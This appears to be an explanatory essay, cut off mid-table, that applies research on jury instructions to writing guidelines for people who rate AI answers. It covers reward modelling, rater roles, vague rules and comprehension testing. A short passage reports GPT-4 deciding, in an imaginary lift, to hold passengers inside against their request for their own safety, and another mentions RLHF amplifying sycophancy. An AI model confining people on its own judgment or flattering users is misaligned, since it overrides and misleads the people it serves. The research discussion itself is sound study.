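# Writing Guidelines for People Who Rate AI Answers: Lessons from Research on Jury Instructions

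## What jurors and AI raters are asked to do

Jury instructions are the statements of law and procedure that a judge gives jurors to apply when deciding a case. Most jurors have no legal training, yet they may have to work out who carries the burden of proof or which losses an injured person can recover. Since the 1970s, psychologists, linguists and lawyers have studied how jurors misunderstand these instructions and which rewrites help.

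Developers of AI models face a similar problem. They train their models partly on the judgments of raters, who are paid to judge AI answers. In the usual task, a preference comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer defines "better" in written guidelines, which the raters apply but had no part in writing. Courts have used that kind of arrangement for more than a century, and researchers have documented its failures in detail.

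### How a jury gets its instructions

English judges originally gave juries no instructions and only answered their questions, not always helpfully. Tiersma (2001), in *The Rocky Road to Legal Reform*, recounts a land case of 1314 in which the jurors protested "We are not men of law" and the judge replied, "Say what you feel." Early American juries also relied largely on common sense. That changed during the nineteenth century, and in 1895 the US Supreme Court held that jurors had no right to decide questions of law, even in criminal trials, so judges had to tell them the law. Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012), in *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations*, describe how appeal courts then reviewed what judges had told juries and ordered new trials when a judge had stated the law wrongly.

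Reversals were expensive, and so was drafting new instructions for every trial. In 1935 William J. Palmer, a judge in Los Angeles, proposed that a committee compile approved instructions for civil cases. His court appointed one, and the committee's 1938 book was the first set of pattern instructions, standard texts for reuse across trials. Most US jurisdictions now have such a set, and in some states judges must use the pattern text whenever it fits the case. The drafters are typically judges and lawyers from opposing sides, such as prosecutors and defence counsel, and few committees include anyone who would read a draft the way a juror does.

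Jurors traditionally get instructions on the law at the end of the trial, but many now get some of them earlier. In the fifty Arizona civil trials that Diamond and colleagues studied, the judge gave general instructions at the start, added directions when upholding an objection or answering a juror's question, and handed each juror a copy of the final instructions. The final instructions averaged seventeen pages, and the first seven were the same in every trial.

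The Californian committee called its collection the *Book of Approved Jury Instructions*, and Tiersma considers the word "approved" significant. The drafters looked for wording that a legislature or a court had already endorsed, because an appeal court can hardly fault a judge for reading a statute to the jury. But legislators and judges write for lawyers, and some of their wording was old. One version of the reasonable-doubt instruction still in use in 2001 came word for word from an 1850 Massachusetts case. Pattern instructions have to serve both the jurors who apply them and the appeal judges who may review them later, but only the appeal judges can overturn a verdict because of the wording.

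Even reformers can be strongly tempted to write for the second audience. Tiersma sat on a Californian task force whose purpose was to write instructions that jurors could understand. The state's penal code describes an accessory as someone who "harbors, conceals, or aids" a felon. The task force considered "helps or hides". Tiersma saw no important difference in meaning, but the task force kept the statutory words.

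An extreme example of this kind of drafting is an Illinois death penalty instruction with four negatives in one sentence. It told jurors to choose a sentence other than death if they did not unanimously find that there were "no mitigating factors sufficient to preclude imposition of a death sentence". Nearly every word is familiar, but the way they are combined makes the instruction hard to follow. Appeals put little pressure on drafters to fix such sentences, since appeal courts presume that jurors understood the judge's instructions. In *Gacy v. Welborn* (1993), a case about those same Illinois instructions, a federal appeal court said this presumption was a rule of law, not a claim about jurors' abilities. A confusing instruction that follows the statute is therefore safer for a judge than a clear one that departs from it. People who take comprehension tests on such instructions often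 get only about half the answers right, although Diamond and colleagues found that real juries did considerably better than those tests predict.

### What a rater reads

No appeals court reviews guidelines for raters, and companies publish few of them. In one short public example, *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) gave raters two chatbot responses and a scale from 1 to 8, and defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters who thought the responses equally good still had to lean one way by picking 4 or 5. As a legal standard, this definition would be close to "Say what you feel", but it may be sensible if the developer wants to know what people like.

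Other guidelines also have a second audience. In an evaluation for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowdworkers earned one cent per comparison for deciding which of two answers better matched a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071) over helpfulness and verbosity. The researchers explained each criterion in ordinary words, and a worker could guess from the equal numbers that both criteria count the same. But the notation came from the researchers' mathematics, much as the wording of a jury instruction can come from a statute.

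Commercial guidelines are usually longer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and a data vendor agree on before work starts. A single invented rule, which no developer is known to use, can stand in for them as a running example:

> Choose the more helpful response, provided that it is not materially less safe or accurate.

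The imagined drafter wants raters to reject the more helpful response if it is materially more dangerous or less accurate than the other. Real projects have similar rules. On the annotation platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each response separately against "bottom-line constraints" such as safety and factual grounding, and only then compare the responses side by side. But a hurried rater could easily read the invented rule as a list of good qualities to trade off against one another, and might still choose a lively, detailed answer with one wrong dosage in it.

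### How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

The developer uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the AI to produce answers that score highly. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the standard version from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

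P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of −1.39 gives 20%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps. The chosen answer also doesn't have to be good, only better than the rejected one.

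Suppose response A is accurate, while response B is livelier but wrong on a point that matters. The invented rule requires A. Suppose also that raters who read the rule as intended pick A 80% of the time, and raters who treat accuracy as one quality among several pick B 80% of the time. With enough such comparisons, and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters' overall choices, the fitted gaps are as follows.

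| What the raters do | Share choosing A | Fitted gap r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| All read the rule as intended | 80% | +1.39 |
| All read it as intended, but one choice in five is a random click | 74% | +1.05 |
| 60% of them share the misreading | 44% | −0.24 |
| All of them share the misreading | 20% | −1.39 |

Random clicks shrink the gap without reversing it. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't undo the shrinkage. With 100 comparisons, the observed share will typically stray about 4 percentage points from 74%, and with 10,000 it will stray by less than half a point. But once more than half the raters share the misreading, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and more data from the same raters only makes that result more certain. A smaller group of misreaders still does damage, but only on the pairs where the rule was supposed to make a difference.

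Majority voting reduces independent errors, but it doesn't correct a misreading that most raters share. If each of three raters errs independently on one pair in five, their majority errs on about one pair in ten. But if 60% of raters share a misreading, they form the majority in about 65% of randomly drawn trios, so voting makes the resulting error slightly more common.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same distinction and formula to stress. They argue that independent fluctuations in raters' moods act like noise, whereas a lasting shift in one direction survives aggregation and can enter the reward model. They propose this as a hypothesis and did not measure stressed raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines raters' shared tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. It proves that, for an idealised reward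 model, the direction of the raters' bias determines the direction of the learned bias. Neither paper traces how a misread guideline affects a reward model, but a misreading would probably have the same effect, because the formula has no term for the reason behind a choice.

Random slips, such as a careless click, may do more harm than the table indicates. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), errors in preference data cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, reward models tend to memorise these errors, and the later stage of training amplifies them.

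### How much of the rating people still do

Nobody outside the companies knows how the work is now split between people and AI models. Lambert calls the exact balance for the latest models unknown. OpenAI has named its users and human trainers among its sources of training data but has not said how much data comes from each, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquires data.

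AI models probably supply most preference labels today. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, reports that AI feedback has become the default, and puts the price of one human preference at between $1 and more than $10, against less than a cent for one from an AI model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, arrived at $1.30 for a human pair and one to two cents for a pair that AI models both wrote and labelled. At those prices, their 105,005 AI-labelled helpfulness pairs cost about $1,100, and the same number from human raters would have cost about $137,000. For comparison, HelpSteer2, a well-known public set with human ratings, has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). Public collections of both kinds are in use. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists HelpSteer2 and votes from the Arena website as human-labelled, and the UltraFeedback and Nectar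 sets as AI-labelled.

Cheap AI labels also work well for training. When Banerjee and colleagues trained models for helpfulness, AI-labelled data did at least as well as human-labelled data at every budget where they tried both. Human data did better for two of three models once its budget reached $13,000, more than ten times the largest AI budget. On summarisation, it never matched AI data. An AI judge compared the results, which could favour models trained on AI labels, but it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

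People still do part of the job. Lambert reports that leading companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that agreement was higher when people guided the AI labelling than when people or AI worked alone. In such a system, a misreading by the human raters can spread to many labels given by the AI.

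In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but is biased. By the arithmetic above, human data has little bias only if raters read their guidelines as the developer intended.

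### Where the two settings differ

Findings about jurors may not apply to AI raters, because jury service is a civic duty and rating is a job. Google hires thousands of raters through the contractor GlobalLogic. One of them describes pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, in ten minutes each, in a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Other raters work under very different conditions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who train AI systems include laid-off professionals, writers and recent holders of advanced degrees. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

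| Difference | Jurors | Raters | Do jury findings apply more or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | One case | The same guidelines over hundreds or thousands of comparisons | Less for early confusion, which practice may clear up; a misreading that nobody corrects just repeats |
| Group or solitary | Jurors deliberate together | A rater usually decides alone | More for experiments on individual readers, less for studies of deliberation |
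| Feedback | Jurors rarely learn whether they applied the law correctly | Some projects calibrate raters, others tell them little | Less where raters hear about their mistakes, more where they do not |
| Pay and time | No pay per verdict and usually no fixed time limit | Pay by the hour or the item, sometimes with a time limit | More, and jury studies may understate the errors |
| Correct answer | The law fixes what an instruction means | Often contested unless the developer has settled it | Less, except for rules with a settled answer |
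| Readers | Mostly lay people | Anyone from crowdworkers to doctors and lawyers | More for crowdworkers, less for specialists |

Feedback is a developer's clearest advantage over a court, because a judge cannot rerun a trial after jurors misread an instruction. In the contracts that Lambert describes, data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the first weeks are for calibration. A developer who spots a misread sentence in week one can rewrite it before week two.

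Expertise in a subject doesn't necessarily help specialist raters interpret a guideline's wording. A doctor who compares medical answers knows medical vocabulary, but is no more likely than other raters to know what the guideline's drafter meant by "materially".

A harder obstacle is that people can disagree about which answer is better. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question that careful reading of a guideline will not settle. Two of the researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' project judged the same 50 pairs per task under the same instructions, and they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summary pairs. Judges and juries also disagree. In a classic study of 3,576 criminal trials, cited by Diamond and colleagues, the judge would have reached the jury's verdict 78% of the time. But an experimenter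 can check a juror's understanding of an instruction against the law, whereas the developer of a rater guideline must first decide what the right answer is.

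## Deciding what the guidelines settle and what raters judge for themselves

Sometimes the developer has no right answer in mind and doesn't want one. Lambert's raters had to pick whichever answer they personally found more useful. They could be careless or dishonest, but they could hardly misread that instruction. Raters can misread a guideline only where it has a correct reading, so before anyone tests or rewrites it, the developer has to decide which questions it settles and which it leaves to the raters.

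### Three jobs a rater might be doing

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on raters' choices.) Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. They should choose as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees can overrule them. Under *evidence*, raters know something the designers don't, either a fact or what some community thinks. Under *authority*, the raters' choice binds the designers because the raters are a representative sample of the public, which Coyne compares to a small legislature.

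Careful people could disagree about the following comparison. A user with a bad back asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. Response A gives the limit printed on the packet. Response B gives the same limit, adds that doctors sometimes prescribe more, and states the higher figure. Both responses are accurate, and B is more informative. Under the invented rule (choose the more helpful response unless it is materially less safe or accurate), the choice depends on whether B is materially less safe. Suppose 100 raters judge the pair and 60 choose A.

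Under extension, the right answer depends on what the developer would consider material. If the developer looks at the pair and decides that adults may know what doctors prescribe, then the 60 raters were wrong, and the guideline probably needs a ruling on such cases.

If the raters are giving evidence about a fact, the question is whether people who read B come to harm more often. Pharmacists' choices would be strong evidence on this question, while the choices of 60 laypeople would be rather weak evidence. A developer who liked B but found that most pharmacists chose A should reconsider. If the raters are giving evidence about public opinion, the 60–40 split is itself the finding.

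The case is stranger when the raters have authority. Suppose the question is now how much risk a chatbot should be free to mention to adults, and the 100 raters are a representative panel that the developer has promised to follow. Then A wins, even if the developer and all the pharmacists prefer B.

The role also affects what the developer should train on. A reward model that reproduces the 60% share gives A a lead of about 0.41. If the developer first reduces the vote to a single label, "A is better", training pushes A's lead as high as the model can make it. Coyne thinks a single label is usually fine for extension and for facts, but inappropriate for public opinion, where the developer wanted to learn the split.

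| Role | Whom to recruit | How to put the question | Is low agreement a bad sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
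| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | No |

Real projects mix these up. Coyne quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences" and who screened raters for agreement with themselves, which is plainly extension. But they also told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whose idea of harm to use. One rater might then guess at company policy while another follows their own conscience, and the reward model is trained on both. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree. That's plausible, but the argument is philosophical, and Coyne leaves it to future work to find out how much instructions change the way raters approach the task.

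Some combinations are incoherent. For example, a developer can't select raters for agreeing with its staff and then claim that the public decided. Most commercial raters probably can't have authority, since vendors recruit and screen them without trying to represent anybody. Coyne would reserve authority for questions such as whether a model should take sides in political controversies. On this view, a company may choose its model's tone itself, but should consult knowledgeable people about a drug dose and the relevant community about what is offensive. One guideline can therefore need several roles, and Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately.

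### Enforcing one view or recording many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, make a simpler distinction, which they tested on people. In *prescriptive* labelling, raters apply the one view set out in the guideline, while in *descriptive* labelling they record the views they already hold. Extension is prescriptive, and in practice so is evidence about facts, but evidence about opinion is descriptive.

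Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered a descriptive question, whether they personally felt the post was hateful. The second group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The table gives the average agreement between raters and Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

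| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the third group had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed no more than people who were giving their personal opinions. (Agreement was 72.5%, but a kappa of 0.15 implies that chance alone would have produced about 68%.) A developer who relies on a one-sentence definition is quite possibly collecting personal opinions. The experiment concerned hate speech, though, and nobody seems to have repeated it with preference comparisons.

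A prescriptive guideline takes a lot of writing. Ideally it would determine the label for every possible item, but no guideline can, so the drafter has to know the subject and the data well enough to foresee the hard cases. The guideline should explain how to choose between labels and give examples, and raters need training and enough time to look things up. This work makes disagreement between raters useful, because it shows that either a rater misapplied the guideline or the guideline has a gap.

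A descriptive guideline can be very short, but the developer has to say whose views it wants and recruit enough of those people. Röttger and colleagues say a representative picture could take dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Majority voting would discard the disagreement that the project is meant to collect, and the developer can't tell from low agreement alone whether raters hold different views or made mistakes.

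Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that a prescriptive guideline can get too long for people to keep in mind, so they fall back on intuition. At Cisco they wrote a separate rule document for each category of harmful content, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. On 392 test conversations, three human annotators with the full document for nonviolent crime failed to agree unanimously 30% of the time, compared with 8% for three AI models that read the same document. For harassment the figures were close, at 4.3% for the humans and 3.8% for the models.

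When Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where most humans disagreed with most models, they found that annotators had flagged content that only looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target. That fits their explanation, but they had no comparison group working from a shorter document, so they can't show that length caused the mistakes.

### When juries decided the law

Courts have tried both arrangements. In 1794, in *State of Georgia v. Brailsford, et al*, Chief Justice John Jay told jurors that judges presumably knew the law better, but that jurors still had a right "to determine the law as well as the fact in controversy". Harrington explains in *The Law-Finding Function of the American Jury* why this seemed natural. Few colonial judges had legal training, and jurors were neighbours who shared most of their beliefs with the judge and the parties. Juries had also protected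 people from the Crown by refusing to convict them under unpopular laws.

Judges ended the practice, sometimes despite statutes to the contrary. Merchants wanted predictable law in civil cases, and by the 1820s judges had largely ended the practice there by ordering new trials when jurors ignored instructions. Criminal juries kept the power for much longer. In a passage reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 3*, one early federal judge warned jurors that "what you declare constitutional to-day, another jury may declare unconstitutional to-morrow."

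Harrington gives another reason for the change. As jury service opened to more kinds of people, judges could no longer count on jurors to share the same beliefs. Asking raters to use their own judgment may work well enough when a few colleagues rate their own model's answers, but it is much less likely to produce one consistent policy from thousands of contractors who have never met.

In *Sparf v. United States*, the 1895 decision that made jury instructions so important, the Supreme Court held that jurors in federal courts must take the law from the judge. It approved a trial judge's instruction that jurors could not lawfully convict the defendants of manslaughter because there was no evidence of it. The Court asked on what ground a conviction could ever be set aside as contrary to law if jurors may decide for themselves what the law is. Similarly, a developer can't mark a rater's choice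 as an error on a question that it told the rater to decide.

In practice, a criminal jury can still ignore the law in the defendant's favour, even though it has no right to, because a court generally can't order a new trial after an acquittal.

Some scholars think lawmakers should learn from such departures. Diamond and colleagues recall that when some 230 felonies were punishable by death, early juries often refused to convict in capital cases, which reportedly led to the end of the death penalty for lesser offences. In the twentieth century, jurors reportedly awarded damages to injured people who were partly at fault, though the law allowed them nothing, and the law later moved closer to what jurors were doing. Diamond and colleagues suggest that lawmakers listen to jurors again on insurance and legal costs. Similarly, if raters understand a guideline and keep rejecting it, the developer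 might reconsider it. But the developer should then change the text for everyone, because otherwise the reward model learns from a mixture of the old policy and the raters' private one.

### What happens when a rule is vague

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) open *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* by putting GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm. A passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 decided to keep the doors shut and hold the couple inside for their own safety. The rule's wording doesn't clearly forbid or require that.

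To measure the problem, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for Claude. Five open AI models then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented on more than 85% of them.

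Legal systems have devices for this, and He and colleagues list several. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. Courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to guide anyone, and can refuse to apply provisions that contradict each other. A hierarchy of laws determines which law prevails in a conflict, precedent ties new decisions to old ones, and canons of interpretation guide how judges read a text. He and colleagues tried two of these devices, canons and redrafting.

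For the canons, they wrote 12 reading strategies, such as keeping narrowly to a rule's words or reading it broadly for its purpose. They then gave the five models one strategy at a time, using five of the most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. The models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they got no strategy. But no strategy helped with every rule, and for some rules only a few helped.

In the redrafting, one model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy, and another rewrote the rule to reduce disagreement among the 12 verdicts. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of judges who give each verdict. With two possible verdicts, entropy runs from 0, when all judges agree, to 1, when they split evenly. One dissenter among 12 gives 0.41. These are the averages on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model had not seen,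 using shortened versions of the rules.

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
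| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The torture rule shows how the first three of these large drops came about. A literal reader would say that a pancake recipe doesn't "discourage and oppose" torture, while a reader who thinks about the rule's purpose would say that this doesn't matter here. When the question is whether the recipe promotes or condones torture, everyone agrees that it doesn't. The new rule is clearer partly because it demands less. A neutral description of torture, for example, might break the old version but satisfy the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but most of the seven people they asked to compare old and new versions saw no substantial shift in meaning. Still, a drafter who looks only at agreement can end up with an unwanted rule that everyone applies identically. No human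 rater applied any of these rules, so neither device has been tested on preference raters.

Evidence from human preference data is harder to interpret. Caputo writes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that raters have "enormous power to control how the AI behaves". Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues tried to measure that power in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). They had GPT-4o decide which of two responses each of 21 principles favoured. Sometimes all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one (consensus), sometimes they were split between the two (conflict), and sometimes no principle favoured either (indifference). Conflict arose in 15–20% of pairs. In Anthropic's public harmlessness data, human raters went against a consensus 28.9% of the time.

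Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from a later project, so the raters had never been given them. Anthropic had largely let the raters use their own intuitions about harm. GPT-4o's reading of the principles may also be wrong in places. The number does show how far a developer's principles can be from its training data if raters never see those principles. Reward models trained on the same data went against the consensus nearly as often, about 22% of the time.

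### Should a clause ever stay vague?

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the result in advance, such as "reject any response that states a dose above the packet limit". A standard, such as "materially less safe", names a quality and leaves the decision-maker to weigh it.

The best argument for standards is that rules sometimes give the wrong result. The dose rule would reject response B in the painkiller example even when a doctor is asking. A rule against all factual errors would reject an excellent answer for getting a book's publication year wrong, which is presumably why the imagined drafter wrote "materially". Standards are also shorter and can cover cases the drafter never thought of.

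Vagueness also helps drafters agree. He et al. note that legislators find it easier to pass a statute when each can read their own preferred meaning into it. The same presumably happens inside companies. If the safety team and the product team can't agree on how much risk is too much, both can probably accept the word "materially".

That second argument is a bad one for rater guidelines, because the teams pass their unresolved dispute on to whichever rater gets the pair. A court eventually interprets a vague statute, publishes its reading and binds later courts. Unless the developer sets up a similar process, each rater reads a vague guideline slightly differently, and the reward model averages those readings.

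Flexibility is a stronger reason to write broadly, but it carries less weight for guidelines than for statutes. Legislators write broadly partly because amending a law is slow. A developer can start with a broad standard, see which pairs divide the raters, and write rulings on those pairs before the next batch of data. Berlin and Swanda work roughly like this, with AI models from different companies as the test readers. The drafters treat disagreement between the models as a sign of a gap in the text, and a person decides what the text should be.

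More drafting won't remove raters' discretion altogether. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs of answers undecided but creates more conflicts between principles, and that narrowing the principles does the reverse. A drafter has to choose whether to leave raters more undecided pairs or more conflicts to judge for themselves.

### Marking each clause

The following procedure combines ideas from Coyne, Röttger and colleagues, Buyl and colleagues, and Berlin and Swanda. Nobody has tested the combination on preference raters.

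1. Split the guideline into clauses that each call for one judgment. The invented rule has four: which response is more helpful, whether it is materially less safe, whether it is materially less accurate, and which of these considerations wins.
2. For each clause, ask what the developer would do if most raters disagreed with its own staff. If it would overrule them, the clause is a fixed rule or a standard. If it would defer because the raters know more, the clause is a standard for raters with the right knowledge. If it would accept whatever the raters like, the clause is the rater's own preference.
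3. To tell fixed rules from standards, write the clause as a yes-or-no test and have two drafters apply it separately to a few dozen real pairs, including awkward ones. If they agree and are happy with the results, mark it as a fixed rule. If the test keeps producing results that neither of them wants, mark it as a standard and attach decided pairs with reasons. If the drafters want different results, they have a policy dispute, and someone with the authority to settle it should do so before any rater sees the clause.
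4. Look for pairs on which two clauses conflict, and write down which one wins. Look also for pairs that no clause decides. Raters may need a way to report a tie there, since a forced choice can record a preference that the rater doesn't really have.
5. Put the mark into the question that raters see. "Does this response meet the criteria?" suits a rule or a standard, and "Which do you personally prefer?" suits a preference.
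6. Check raters against the developer's answers only on fixed rules and standards. For standards that depend on expertise, the answers should come from experts. On preference clauses, keep the full split of votes, and don't remove raters for being in the minority.

Applied to the invented rule, the marks might look like this.

| Clause | Mark | What the drafter still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
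| Choose the more helpful response | Rater's own preference | Whether raters should answer for themselves or for the user |
| Not materially less safe | Standard | Decided pairs on both sides of the line, including the painkiller pair |
| Not materially less accurate | Standard, for raters who can check the facts | A ruling on which errors matter, such as those that could change what the user does |
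| "Provided that" | Fixed rule | A plain statement that extra helpfulness never makes up for a material failure of safety or accuracy |

A company that builds a medical assistant might reasonably mark the first clause as a standard too and have doctors decide what helps a patient.

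## Testing whether people understand and apply instructions

Raters can misread a fixed rule or a standard, so the developer needs to know how many of them do. Asking them whether the guideline is clear is the easiest check, but jurors' answers to similar questions are a poor guide to how well they understand their instructions. Diamond and colleagues cite a survey of criminal juries in which 84% of jurors said the law was clear and understandable after the judge had instructed them. But when researchers test jurors and mock jurors on their instructions, average scores are often between 45% and 65%.

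Those were different people in different cases, so the gap could have other causes. But *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (Severance and Loftus, 1982) describes a study of draft Pennsylvania instructions that compared jurors' confidence with investigators' ratings of their understanding. The jurors thought they understood more than they did. Some jurors in other surveys were confident in their own understanding but less sure about the rest of the jury's.

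### Three kinds of test

In a paraphrase test, people hear or read an instruction and explain it in their own words. In 1979, Charrow and Charrow used this method on California civil instructions, which they presented orally. One sentence they worked on told jurors never to "speculate to be true any insinuation suggested by a question asked a witness". A good paraphrase might be "don't assume something happened just because a lawyer's question hints at it".

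Other researchers supply the answers and ask people to recognise the right one. In *Tackling Legalese* (2014), people heard six sample jury instructions and then answered true/false questions about them. A typical question might be whether a defendant has to prove his innocence. Severance and Loftus used multiple choice. One of their questions, about the intent to commit a crime, had four options: nobody can prove intent without a psychologist's testimony, nobody can prove it because it is in a person's mind, jurors assume it whenever there is a crime, and (the correct answer) it can be proved when someone acts with a clear purpose.

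Application tests give people new facts and ask for a decision. In one of Severance and Loftus's stories, a car dealer accuses a man of hot-wiring a car and driving it 200 miles to the ocean. The story ends with the proposed conclusion that the man must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was never near the scene or in the car. Readers rate their agreement from −3 to +3. They should disagree, because the prosecution has to prove its case.

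All of these would work for the invented rule (choose the more helpful response, provided that it is not materially less safe or accurate).

| Test | Possible item | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Explain in your own words when you should reject the more helpful response. | Memory, skill at explaining, and how strictly the researcher marks |
| True/false | A much more helpful response can make up for a dangerous error. (False) | Guessing, which alone scores 50% |
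| Multiple choice | Response A is more helpful but gets a dose wrong. Do you choose A, B or whichever you like better overall? | Guessing, and wrong options that are easy to rule out |
| Application | Two new responses, one lively with a wrong dose and one dull but accurate | Common sense, and whether the rater notices the wrong dose |

The same reader can therefore get quite different scores on different tests. People who couldn't explain an instruction may still recognise a correct statement of it. A rater can know the rule and still fail to notice the wrong dose, or pick the accurate response without having understood the rule. The score from guessing also varies between tests. Severance and Loftus counted an application answer as correct if it was on the correct side of zero, so someone who picked points on the seven-point scale at random would be right 43% of the time.

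A developer wants raters to apply the guideline, so application items are the most important. Comprehension items help explain a bad result. If raters answer the questions correctly but fail on the pairs, rewording the rule probably won't help much. They may need more time or a way to check facts.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Charrow and Charrow's participants paraphrased 54% of the essential terms correctly, according to Diamond and colleagues. Elwork and colleagues, in *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982), showed videotaped instructions to 314 people. An examiner then asked each person, in a separate room, short-answer questions about jurors' general duties and the legal issues in the case. Accuracy was 51% for a complex case and 65% for a simpler one. Steele and Thornburg (1988), in *Jury Instructions*, found that jurors understood less than half of the pattern instructions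 tested. Real jurors did little better, answering 58% of a questionnaire correctly after civil trials in Wyoming.

Most adults already know something about trials, so these scores of about half don't show how much people learned from the instructions. A person who has only watched courtroom dramas can probably answer a question about the presumption of innocence. To find out what an instruction adds, researchers have to give the same test to people who never received the instruction.

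The results of such comparisons are discouraging. *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand* (Severance, Greene and Loftus, 1984) describes an experiment in which Florida jurors watched a video of standard criminal instructions and then missed 27% of the test items. On four of the nine topics, including reasonable doubt and the meaning of "breaking and entering", they did no better than jurors who hadn't seen the video. In another experiment, Elwork and colleagues showed people a whole trial and found no reliable difference between those who got Michigan's pattern instructions on negligence and those who got none.

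Reifman, Gusick and Ellsworth (1992, summarised by Diamond and colleagues) surveyed real jurors after their trials. On most legal issues, jurors who had received instructions on the issue were no more accurate than jurors who hadn't. The researchers couldn't assign jurors to instructions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits the results of the experiments.

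### Severance and Loftus's experiment

Severance and Loftus tested both comprehension and application in an experiment with 216 University of Washington students who were registered to vote. The students watched an hour-long video of a staged burglary trial, in which the defendant, accused of taking tools from a building site, admitted to one earlier conviction. A third of the students then got no instructions, another third heard Washington's general pattern instruction on jurors' duties, and the rest heard that instruction plus specific ones on intent, reasonable doubt and the earlier conviction. The last, a limiting instruction, allowed jurors to use the conviction only to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony. Half the students in each group deliberated before the test.

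Everyone answered 30 multiple-choice comprehension items and judged ten new stories. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Topic and test | No instructions | General only | General and specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, comprehension | 39.1 | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| Intent, application | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| Reasonable doubt, comprehension | 32.1 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
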